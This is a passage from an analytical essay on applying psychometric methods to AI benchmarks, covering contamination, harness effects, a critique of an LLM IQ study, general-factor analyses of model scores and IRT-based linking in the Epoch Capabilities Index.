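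In a footnote to their framework, Burnell and colleagues accept that mechanisms such as short-term memory are specific to human brains and may not be relevant to AI systems. They would measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, however it does so. For example, an evaluator could test whether a model still follows an instruction it received 200 pages earlier. This is a reasonable thing to measure, but the digit-span norms don't apply to it.

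Reading tests have a similar problem. Models receive text as numerical codes for chunks of characters, so they don't have to make out letters on a page. Burnell and colleagues note that this makes reading easier in one sense but also contributes to models' trouble with spelling. A reading test could therefore contain comprehension items that favour models and spelling items that favour people, and the two biases could cancel out in the total score.

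### Contamination

Contamination is a form of DIF with a known cause. If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and can solve a share p of the rest, its expected score is c + (1 − c)p. For example, a model that has memorised 30% of the answers and can solve 60% of the remaining questions has an expected score of 72%.

One way to check for contamination is to keep some questions private. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts, has a private set for measuring how far models have overfitted to the public one, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*. If the two sets are equally hard and a model scores 72% on the public set and 60% on the private one, the formula gives c = (0.72 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 30%. The calculation is invalid if the sets differ in difficulty, which is why GPT-4o's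 31-point gap between online and offline IQ puzzles was hard to interpret. The check also becomes less sensitive as models improve. A model that gets 97% of the private questions right can gain at most three points from memorising the public ones, though contamination then has little effect on the score.

### Unequal conditions

A newly written exam also guards against contamination. The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026) describes how a reporter tested three AI products on South Korea's latest university entrance exam. Claude Opus 5.5, a paid model, answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions correctly. The free version of Perplexity got 71 right and free ChatGPT got 60. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain these scores, provided that none of the products looked up the official key.

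However, the products did not sit the exam as students do. The reporter left out the listening questions. Claude used Python to list every possibility in two probability questions and check its answers. Perplexity left two questions blank because it could not extract a chart and a graph from the PDF files, a problem that students with a printed paper do not have. ChatGPT marked 12 of its 46 mathematics answers as unconfirmed, where a student would have guessed, and got two of the others wrong. It therefore scored 70% of all the questions but 94% of those it committed to.

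The Korea Times says that the trial was not a controlled ranking of the products. The trial is even less suited to ranking them against students. It does show that Opus 5.5 can solve the written questions when it has Python and images of the pages, which is impressive even without converting the result to a human rank.

### Model or harness

Claude's use of Python also makes it unclear whether the exam tested the model alone or the model together with its harness. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, partly because companies often do not disclose how their products work internally and the parts may be impossible to separate. They add that results for the model alone would not show how the deployed product performs.

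Burnell and two of his co-authors later made the opposite choice as part of another team. That team's paper, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), restricted its benchmark to single questions and answers so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the models had no system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), web search or code.

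Either choice can be right. A hospital buying a product should test the product. Someone who wants to know how fast models are improving has to hold the harness (the software around the model) constant, because otherwise changes in it contribute to the trend. Suppose a bare model scores 60% one year, and its successor scores 80% with a search tool but 65% without one. Fifteen of the 20 points gained came from the search tool.

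### Rewording and retries

Humanity's First Exam tests whether a model that can answer an easy question does so every time. Its 544 prompts, some with images, form 136 families, each with a seed question and three close variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout. One question is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got 96 to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, and they solved every family if one success in four tries was enough. Under the strictest score, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries, 16 correct answers in all. On that score, the top five averaged 85.8%, and the full set of 18 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

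The best model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which according to Faisal got 97.8% of prompts right on a single try. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in only 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of families. It did so in 92.4%, so its errors must cluster. They all fall in roughly ten of the 136 families, with between four and five wrong answers out of 16 in each, on average. Astra seems to have a few specific weaknesses rather than a general tendency to make mistakes, and a benchmark that includes each question only once would often miss them. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning time helped much less than with text and symbols.

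One check of invariance is to reword a question, which changes the score but not the ability the question should require. Another is to shuffle the options in a multiple-choice question. If a model's answer depends on whether the right option comes first or third, part of its score measures sensitivity to position.

The exam is less suitable for comparing models with people because of how its designers chose the questions. In May and June 2026 they tried each seed four times on five models and kept it only if at least one attempt failed. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was easy for a person and that failure would look absurd. This procedure deliberately selects items with DIF, so a low score shows where models and people differ, but not which of them is more able overall. The selection also leans towards the weaknesses of those five models. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s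 First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months, but a later model could do better partly by having different weaknesses.

### The human baseline

Faisal reports that four people attempted each seed question, and a question stayed in the exam only if at least three of them got it right. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Astra scored 97.8%, higher than the human average even though the questions were chosen because people find them easy. However, the raters' figure covers only the seeds, while Astra's also covers the variants.

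Those human figures have no equivalent of the strict score. A person who got each question right 90.8% of the time, with random errors, would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. If their errors clustered as Astra's do, they would do so much more often. Testing people this way would be difficult, because someone who sees the same picture of coffee mugs four times remembers the earlier answer, whereas a model starts afresh on each try.

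Four raters are also too few to establish that a question is easy. If 40% of people would get a question wrong, there is still a 48% chance that at least three of four raters get it right. More raters would fix this, but they cannot help if the official answers are wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, concluded that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. An expert who followed the published literature could lose marks on many of these questions, while a model that had memorised the answer key would not. At high scores, such a benchmark could rank the model above the expert.

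### An IQ study with impossible scores

Even with a correct key, someone has to decide whether a reply matches it. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) uses two ways of marking. Exact-match marking gives a point only when the reply is identical to the expected answer. In the other method, a second language model judges whether the reply contains the right idea. From the results, the paper concludes that tests based on CHC theory are fundamentally incompatible with language models. It reports testing nine models, but lists one of them twice and tabulates results for eight.

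The main claim is about crystallised knowledge, where the abstract reports exact-match accuracy as both approaching zero and 100%. In the results, all eight models score 100% on exact match in this domain, and their judge scores range from 25 to 62%. Exact-match scores are near zero in reading and writing, where they range from 0 to 20%, so the abstract's near-zero figure probably belongs to that domain.

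The 100% figures can't be right either. A reply identical to the expected answer must contain the right idea, so a competent judge would never give it a lower mark. In Reddy's own example of a crystallised question, a model that names Paris as the capital of France in a full sentence gets zero by exact match. A fault in the marking software or the records would explain all this more simply than a paradox about machine intelligence.

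Other results have similar problems. The judge's instructions, as printed, give correct and incorrect replies the same score of 1.0. Gemini 2.5 Flash has an IQ of 121.4 by one method and 80.7 by another. Claude 3 Opus has an IQ of 85 by both methods, despite higher judge scores than Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four domains. Four of the eight models have IQs of exactly 85, 100 or 115, which look more like default values than measurements because they are the human average and the points one standard deviation either side.

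One finding is still plausible. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 98% on quantitative questions when graded by the judge and 30% by exact match, and correct answers in the wrong format would produce such a gap. This supports the warning that marking rules written for short human replies may underrate models, but it is not evidence about whether CHC abilities exist in models.

### Whether to use human tests at all

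Hernández-Orallo made a stronger case against human tests several years earlier. His chapter *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, written around 2021, gives six reasons for not using them directly on AI. The first is that they lack measurement invariance outside the human population, and even outside the adult human population. The others include the fact that people and AI systems use very different amounts of data and computing power, and that developers can build a system for a particular test. He also points out that when AI "solved" two tests, a different system had usually solved each one.

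That last reason is out of date, because one model can now attempt the whole range of tests, and so is his observation that systems built for IQ puzzles could do nothing else. The argument about invariance does not depend on how good the systems are. Hernández-Orallo adds that a list of abilities drawn from human data may treat two different things as one ability because they are correlated in people, though they need not be correlated in a machine.

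To fix this, he would prefer a scale that does not depend on any population. As a last resort, he would accept percentiles of the human distribution, but not a single human average labelled "human-level performance". On a task that nearly everyone does equally well, though, a tiny improvement could take a model from the 20th percentile to the 80th.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality instead. They compare results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many researchers treat as a test of machine intelligence, with results on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two replies. The models that did better on one did not necessarily do better on the other. Dhar and colleagues define the generality of a model M as its expected performance over the tasks it may face:

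E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of each task. The formula contains no θ, so we can use it without showing that a hidden ability is the same in people and machines, but we have to choose Q. If a model scores 90% on coding and 30% on everything else, its generality is 60% when half of the tasks are coding and 36% when a tenth are. An employer can choose Q by listing the work to be done, but there is no obvious list for "cognition in general".

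An average can hide important differences, since one model may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. Dhar and colleagues therefore also measure generality. They plot a model's success against task difficulty h, calculate the spread S of that curve, and use 1/S as the measure. A small spread means that the model's successes fall within a narrow range of difficulty, ideally at the easy end.

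This measure isn't enough on its own, because it can fall when capability rises. If a model succeeds at every task up to difficulty H and fails at every harder one, the formula gives S² = H³/12. A second model whose limit is 2H can do everything the first can and more, but its 1/S is only about a third as large. The measure also brings back the problem of invariance, because it needs a single order of difficulty for all tasks, and that order depends on who is taking the test. For example, counting coffee mugs is easy for people but hard for some models that solve advanced mathematics.

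Dhar and colleagues also do not rule out a hidden ability. In their thought experiment, an engineer building robots for handball, badminton and polo assumes that "athletic intelligence" underlies all three sports. They conclude that no finite set of hidden quantities could account for performance in these sports. But three quantities, one for each sport, would trivially account for it. The useful question is whether a few hidden quantities can account for performance on many tasks, and answering it requires data.

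### Comparisons that survive

Burnell and colleagues answer the worry about alien mechanisms by judging what a system accomplishes, regardless of how. That is good enough for comparing results. If 1,000 adults and a model do the same unpublished tasks with the same tools, and the model beats 700 of them, it did better than 70% of that sample, even if it used a method no human has ever used. If the tasks are a random draw from a larger pool, such as all the tax returns an office handles in a year, the result also extends to the rest of the pool.

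When a score at the 70th percentile is labelled "memory" or "attention", readers will assume that the system can do whatever else a person with that score can do. That assumption requires test scores to relate to other work in the same way for people and models. Evaluators could check this by giving both groups the memory test and a practical job, such as managing a project's correspondence for a week. If people and models with equal test scores do equally well at the job, there is some support for interpreting a model's percentile as we would a person's. If the models do consistently worse, the percentile overstates what they can do. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to establish how their ten faculties relate to real-world performance.

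An IQ score for a language model depends on the same assumption with much less support, because most scores in circulation come from a single type of puzzle, often given under conditions that the norm sample never had. The human rank is the least trustworthy part of such a result. The raw score can still be useful for comparing models that take the same private questions in the same harness. Invariance can also fail between models, for instance if one developer trained on similar puzzles or only one model can read images. But evaluators can look for these failures far more easily, because they can run both models on as many further tests as they like.

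## The general factor in AI benchmark results

Researchers can repeat Spearman's analysis of schoolboys with language models, using benchmarks in place of school subjects. This compares models only with each other. The studies since 2023 have all found a positive manifold. Most have also found a general factor that explains more of the variance than *g* does among people, and one reports that the factor has begun to break up.

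### From a table of scores to a factor

The data are a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The analyst rescales each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the total variance equals the number of benchmarks, K, and then computes the correlation between every pair of columns. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the scores, with squared weights adding up to 1, that varies most across models. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier components. The eigenvalues add up to K, so the first eigenvalue divided by K is the first component's share of the total variance.

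If every pair of benchmarks correlates at r, the first eigenvalue is

λ₁ = 1 + (K − 1)r

and each of the others is 1 − r. Five benchmarks that all correlate at 0.5 have a first eigenvalue of 3, or 60% of the variance. Five unrelated benchmarks would still give the first component 20%, and two unrelated benchmarks would give it 50%, so a short list of benchmarks makes any general factor look stronger.

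Analysts also need a rule for how many components to keep. The Kaiser criterion keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1, since a component below that explains less variance than a single benchmark. In small samples, chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 anyway. To correct for this, Horn's parallel analysis compares the real eigenvalues with those from random data, which can be made by shuffling each column thousands of times. It keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than chance would usually produce. The two rules give different results for one of Krakauer's datasets, which has nine models' scores on six benchmarks. The second eigenvalue is 1.49, so the Kaiser criterion keeps two components. But 5% of the shuffled tables had a second eigenvalue above 1.92, so parallel analysis keeps only one.

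Unlike PCA, factor analysis, the method behind most research on *g*, follows Spearman in splitting each score into a common part and a part specific to the test, which includes measurement error. PCA doesn't separate these parts, so if one benchmark has an odd answer format that lowers some models' scores, the effect ends up in the components. When all correlations between K benchmarks equal r, the general factor accounts for a share r of the variance in factor analysis, while the first component in PCA accounts for r + (1 − r)/K. For five benchmarks correlating at 0.5, the shares are 50% and 60%. The gap narrows with higher correlations or more benchmarks.

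### What the studies found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues published the first such factor analysis in 2023, three years before the Google DeepMind framework of ten faculties. Ilić and Gignac followed in 2024. Two more studies appeared in 2026. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh), also from 2026, analyses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis and then introduces three new tests.

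| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and others, 2023 | 29 | Tasks from the HELM collection | Factor analysis | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 65.6% of all variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% of all variance |
| Krakauer | 19, from a table of 39 | 5, from a table of 14 | PCA | 90% of all variance |
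| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis | 72% of shared variance |

The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable. "Shared variance" excludes the variance specific to each test, so a factor's share of it is larger. Krakauer compares his 90% with the 40 to 60% usual for people, but PCA on five human tests that correlate at 0.47 would give a first component that explains 58% of the variance. The difference between models and people is still large.

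The 2023 study looks like an exception because it found three factors. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues called them language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, so the three could themselves share a general factor, as the broad abilities do in CHC theory. Twenty-nine models are very few for this kind of analysis, and the fit was poor. The comparative fit index was 0.70, when it should be at least 0.90 and a perfect fit is 1.

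Ilić and Gignac first tested a structure chosen in advance from CHC theory, with four broad abilities under one general factor. It failed because the best fit gave two of the abilities negative residual variances, and a variance can't be negative. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly. They finally accepted a model with a general factor for all 12 tests, a second factor for the tests of knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of very similar tests. They arrived at this version after seeing how the earlier ones failed, so it needs checking on new AI models.

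The general factor in that study is also stronger than it would be with more varied tests. Nine of the 12 tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, while the average correlation across all 12 tests was 0.73. Ilić and Gignac point out that very long tests correlate more highly because chance affects them less. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, and the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales correlate at 0.55 to 0.60 in people. Comparing short text-only tests with short verbal tests therefore removes most of the difference between models and people.

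The nine MMLU tests may also correlate because the models fall into two groups. Scores on the two history tests have a kurtosis, a measure of a distribution's shape, of about −1.6. A flat distribution has a kurtosis of −1.2 and two equal spikes have −2, so there is probably one group near the 25% expected from guessing and another much higher. Anything that separates the groups will make all nine tests correlate, even something as simple as whether a small model can handle four-option questions at all.

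Haznitrama and colleagues give better evidence that the factor is not specific to one benchmark or to the small open models of early 2024. Parallel analysis again indicated one factor, and all ten benchmarks had loadings (correlations with the factor) above 0.76.

### Whether the factor is breaking up

Krakauer's table covers models from February 2019 to December 2025, but more than half of its cells are empty. Only 19 models have scores on all five of his core benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The eigenvalues for these scores are 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03.

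The effective dimensionality, (Σλ)² / Σλ², is one way to summarise such a list. It equals 5 if the five eigenvalues are the same and 1 if all the variance lies on one component. Here it is 5.03² / 20.39, or about 1.2, so the 19 models differ along little more than one dimension. Krakauer gives 1.23 but elsewhere reports that the figure rises to 1.9 once the sample includes reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). The 1.9 can't describe the same 19 models, because the first component's share would then be at most 73%, and he puts it at 90%.

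His argument for a "rise and fall" of the general factor depends on splitting the models by release date. He uses four benchmarks for this, leaving out GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component | Second eigenvalue, as published | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
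| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

The last column corrects a slip in the arithmetic. Krakauer divides by the number of models, n, when he standardises the scores, but by n − 1 when he computes the correlations, and this multiplies every eigenvalue by n/(n − 1). The effect is trivial for a hundred models but adds 50% for three. Without it, the second eigenvalue of the first period falls below the Kaiser threshold of 1, and the apparent second factor disappears. (His own parallel analysis uses the corrected values for the two middle periods.)

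For the last period the corrected value is still above 1. Krakauer suggests that a second factor now separates deep reasoning from broad recall, but says that four models can't confirm this. Four models can differ along only three dimensions, so three eigenvalues add up to 4 and average 1.33. A second eigenvalue above 1 is therefore common even in random data. With four models, the squared correlation between two unrelated benchmarks averages one third by chance, which gives four unrelated benchmarks an effective dimensionality of about 2, close to the 1.9 found for the last period. These results can't show whether the general factor has split in two, the benchmarks have nothing in common, or abilities are still correlated and the four models were an unlucky sample. A correlation of 0.43 among four models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.9 to 0.98.

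Krakauer's evidence is stronger for the two middle periods. Across all five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%. He argues that the drop is real because models released within six months of each other have little time trend to inflate their correlations, and he attributes it to companies adopting different designs. But the earlier period lasted 13 months, so it had more of a time trend.

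The drop could also come from a narrower spread of ability. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part and a part specific to the benchmark, and the general part has three times the standard deviation of the specific part. The correlation between benchmarks is then 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.90. If the next group of models differ only half as much in general ability, the correlation falls to 2.25 / (2.25 + 1), or 0.69. With five benchmarks, the first component's share falls from 92% to 75%, close to what Krakauer observed, even though the structure of ability is the same. The mean score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left less room for the better models to outscore the others.

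He finds further signs of specialisation in the remainders left after subtracting the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations among these remainders are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that models trade ability in one area for ability in another, such as coding for knowledge. However, the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark must be offset by negative ones elsewhere. If the remainders have equal spread, their average correlation is −1/(K − 1) for K benchmarks, or −0.25 for five, even when there are no trade-offs.

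MATH and GPQA Diamond are one of the pairs that stay positively correlated, at 0.59, perhaps because both draw on long chains of reasoning. But this correlation was 0.92 in the first of the two middle periods and 0.13 in the second, and seven models are too few to tell whether it really changed.

Krakauer also reports that adding one model, DeepSeek V3, to the sample rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees. He takes this as a sign that models now leave procedural work to tools such as code interpreters. The cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994, so the old and new components weight the benchmarks almost identically. These benchmarks were also meant for models without tools, so they are poor evidence about how models use tools.

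### Why the scores rise together

A general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose that four models come out each year and are tested on two unrelated skills, such as translating poetry and solving chess puzzles. In the first year each model scores 20 or 30 on each skill, and the four models cover all four combinations. In the second year the possible scores are 40 and 50, and in the third they are 60 and 70, again in every combination. The correlation between the two skills is zero within each year but 0.91 across all twelve models, because the models from the third year beat those from the first at both skills. If five unrelated skills improved in this way, the first component would account for 93% of the variance, slightly more than Krakauer found in his 19 models.

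To allow for this, Krakauer fits a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyses how far each model is above or below it. Release date accounts for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. This procedure would reduce the correlation in the invented example to zero. In the real data, all ten correlations stay positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component accounts for 77% of the remaining variance. Models that score above the trend for their release date on one benchmark therefore tend to do so on the others.

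Model size is an obvious possible reason for the general factor. Companies often release small, medium and large versions of a model together, and the large one usually scores highest on every benchmark. The usual measure of size is the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between parameter count and the general factor. The gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters and more gradual after that.

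*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, tries to separate model size from capability, using public leaderboard scores for open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles. For each task, the thesis fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the logarithm of the parameter count, starting from the score expected from guessing. It then correlates the residuals across tasks. The average correlation falls from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the variance. Parameter count therefore explains some, but not most, of the positive manifold.

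The thesis goes further and calls the general factor an illusion produced by size. An ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks gives one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. In the thesis's own model, the three largest factors have 41%, 36% and 14%. That model differs from the ordinary analysis in two ways. It lets parameter count influence each factor, and it replaces the straight-line relation between factors and scores with an S-shaped one. With the S-shaped relation alone, the shares are 41%, 37% and 14%, so the new curve broke up the dominant factor, not the allowance for size. Even the more even split doesn't rule out a general factor, because the model allows its factors to correlate with one another. Adding size does improve the balance between fit and complexity by the two standard measures, which supports including it in the model but doesn't show that size produces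 the general factor.

Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale. A model with 10 billion parameters can outperform an older one with 70 billion if its developer trained it on more or better text. Some of the remaining 49% could therefore still be due to scale, if scale includes training data. Another weakness is that the thesis removed only models with missing scores from its sample. Ilić and Gignac, who used the same leaderboard, removed 85% of their models to avoid counting near-copies as separate models.

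If date and parameter count don't account for the whole factor, the models' shared design and training data may help explain the rest. Nearly all these models are transformers trained on overlapping collections of internet text. These similarities can't create a general factor by themselves, because something that is the same in every model can't explain why the models differ. But some models may have absorbed more of the common text than others. Since the text covers law, medicine and arithmetic together, a model that absorbs more of it improves at all three. This explanation resembles Thomson's sampling theory of *g*, with passages of text in place of elementary mental processes. Alternatively, some models may have learned a better general method of reasoning, which they apply to every subject. That would be a common cause of the kind Spearman had in mind.

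The two explanations lead to different predictions about abilities that no benchmark in the sample covers. A better general method should help with unfamiliar tasks, while absorbing more text should help mainly with what people write about. Haznitrama and colleagues provide some evidence from ten models, which they gave three adapted psychological tests. The models' average on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, which is consistent with either explanation. But one test, a set of picture puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. In another, a model had to search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening the empty ones. Several models scored near zero on the harder picture version, although they had the full record of their moves. GPT-5's score in one picture condition rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a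 text description accompanied the image.

A sample of ten is too small to settle the matter, and weak visual perception could hide good reasoning. Still, the results are consistent with a factor that covers text much better than it covers cognition as a whole. An experiment would test this more directly than further correlations would. Developers could train two copies of a model identically, give one of them extra practice in mathematics, and see whether it also improves at law or planning. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning skill at the kinds of problems covered in the models' training.

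### What the factor's share says about breadth

Krakauer proposes that a claim of progress towards AGI should mean that a single component of the correlation matrix is coming to account for performance across all tasks. On this view, AI is moving away from general intelligence if the first component's share of the variance falls. This view confuses how closely abilities are linked with how high they are. Adding 20 points to every model's score on every benchmark would be an enormous advance, but it would leave every correlation, and therefore the first component's share, unchanged.

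Very broad ability could even make the general factor vanish. If thirty models all scored between 95 and 99 on five hard benchmarks, with small, unrelated differences due to luck, any correlations would be due to chance. The first component would have about 30% of the variance, which is typical of thirty models on five unrelated benchmarks. By Krakauer's criterion these models would show no general intelligence, though each could do almost every task in the benchmarks. A fall in the first component's share can therefore mean that models are specialising, or that all of them are approaching the maximum score.

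The share also depends on which benchmarks are included. Krakauer's first component accounts for 90% of the variance on five benchmarks and 62% on six, although the number of models with complete scores also falls, from 19 to nine. HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, correlate at only 0.04 in his data. Adding several more coding benchmarks, or removing the existing one, would change the share even if the models stayed the same. To use the share as a measure over time, a researcher would have to keep the benchmarks fixed, include models with a similar spread of ability in each period, and have far more than four to eight models per period. Even then, the share would describe only the differences between models, and measuring breadth would still require a cognitive profile.

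Each model's score on the general factor is closer to what people mean by a level of ability. Krakauer rescales these scores so that the weakest of his 19 models, Llama 2 70B Chat, gets 0 and the strongest, o1-preview, gets 100. GPT-4 gets 58 and GPT-4o gets 86. Because the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, calculating a model's factor score is almost the same as averaging its standardised benchmark scores. The factor scores rose with release date over the same years that he reports the factor was weakening. But GPT-4's score only places it relative to the other 18 models, and adding a model stronger than o1-preview to the sample would lower it.

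The share of variance does help show whether one such score is a fair summary. At 90%, a single number captures most of the differences between models on those benchmarks, while at 64%, two models with the same overall score may have quite different strengths. A strong general factor is a good reason to place models on one scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does with results from many benchmarks, but it doesn't make the units on that scale equal.

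## Placing models from different years on one capability scale

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a hard American school mathematics competition. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME. These scores come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Later models could beat GPT-4 by at most eight points on GSM8K, and OTIS Mock AIME could barely distinguish GPT-4 from a model that knew no mathematics. Epoch AI also finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so comparing models from 2023 with models from 2026 means linking several benchmarks.

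Schools have a similar problem, since a seven-year-old and a fourteen-year-old can't usefully take the same mathematics test. Psychometricians address this with vertical scaling, in which neighbouring year groups take tests that share some questions. If eight-year-olds and nine-year-olds both answer the same ten questions, their results show how far apart the two groups are, and the remaining questions in both tests can then be placed on one scale. Repeating this for each pair of neighbouring year groups produces a single scale for all ages. However, errors build up along the chain. The subject also changes from arithmetic to algebra, so the top of the scale may measure a different ability from the bottom.

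AI benchmarks have both problems. GSM8K consists of short word problems, while some newer benchmarks ask a model to operate a computer. School testers also plan which questions the tests will share, whereas AI researchers mostly have to use whatever results exist.

### From the Rasch model to a slope

Percentages are a poor way to join tests, because the gap between two models in percentage points depends on which test they took. Linking requires a gap that stays the same from test to test. The simple model from item response theory (IRT) that helped to explain biased questions provides one. Named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, it assumes that the odds of a right answer are the test-taker's strength s divided by the question's difficulty d:

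P / (1 − P) = s / d

Taking natural logarithms, and writing θ for ln s and b for ln d, gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

and solving for P gives the formula used earlier:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)) = σ(θ − b)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In this model, b cancels out when two test-takers are compared on the same question, so their log-odds of answering correctly differ by θ₁ − θ₂ however hard the question is.

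The Elo rating system used in chess is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of the question and different units. Player A's expected score against player B is 1 / (1 + 10^−((R_A − R_B)/400)), where R is a player's rating. A lead of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds by ten, which is equivalent to a lead of 2.3 units on the Rasch scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that chess puzzles have Elo ratings too, so puzzles and players can be placed on the same scale.

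The Rasch model assumes that every question separates strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each question its own slope a, so that P = σ(a(θ − b)). With a steep slope, the chance of success climbs from near zero to near one over a small range of ability. The difference in log-odds between two test-takers on a question is a(θ₁ − θ₂), so dividing it by a gives their difference in ability.

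### Comparing two models through a third

In Epoch AI's figures, Llama 2 70B, an open model Meta released in 2023, has a score on GSM8K but not on the mathematics competition, while GPT-5 has a score on the competition but not on GSM8K. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, has scores on both.

| Model | GSM8K | Log-odds | OTIS Mock AIME | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70% | 0.85 | | |
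| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 2.31 | 7% | −2.59 |
| GPT-5 | | | 87% | 1.90 |

If we treat each benchmark as a single question and assume that both have a slope of 1, GPT-4o mini is 1.47 units ahead of Llama 2 on arithmetic, and GPT-5 is 4.49 units ahead of GPT-4o mini on the competition. GPT-5 is therefore just under 6 units ahead of Llama 2, which makes its odds of success nearly 400 times as high. We can then predict the two missing scores: about 2% for Llama 2 on the competition and 99.9% for GPT-5 on arithmetic.

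If GPT-4 is the link instead, with its scores of 92% and 1%, the lead is about 8 units. Most of the difference between the estimates comes from the very low competition scores, because small changes in a percentage near zero make large changes in log-odds. If GPT-4 had scored 2% instead of 1%, the lead would have been 0.7 units smaller.

The gaps between models also depend on the benchmarks' slopes. If the competition's slope were twice that of GSM8K, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o mini would be 2.24 units instead of 4.49, and its lead over Llama 2 would be 3.71. Three models are too few to determine which slope is right, so a usable scale has to be fitted to many models and many benchmarks together.

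### The equation behind the index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the two-parameter model to whole benchmarks:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The left-hand side is the score of model m on benchmark b, from 0 to 1. C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope α_b depends on how widely the benchmark's questions range in difficulty, because scores rise more gradually with capability when a benchmark mixes trivial questions with very hard ones. IRT normally uses answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used overall scores because nothing more detailed is published for many benchmarks.

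Only the scores are known at the start. A score of 20% could mean a weak model or a hard benchmark, and we can only tell which by comparing it with other models' scores on that benchmark and the same model's scores on other benchmarks. The fit therefore has to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

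About four fifths of the 6,802 cells in the table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks were empty. The fit adds up errors only over the scores that exist, and the equation can then predict the missing ones. Ho and colleagues dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks to ensure enough overlap. But the gaps are not random, because developers stop running old tests on new models and may prefer not to publish a poor result.

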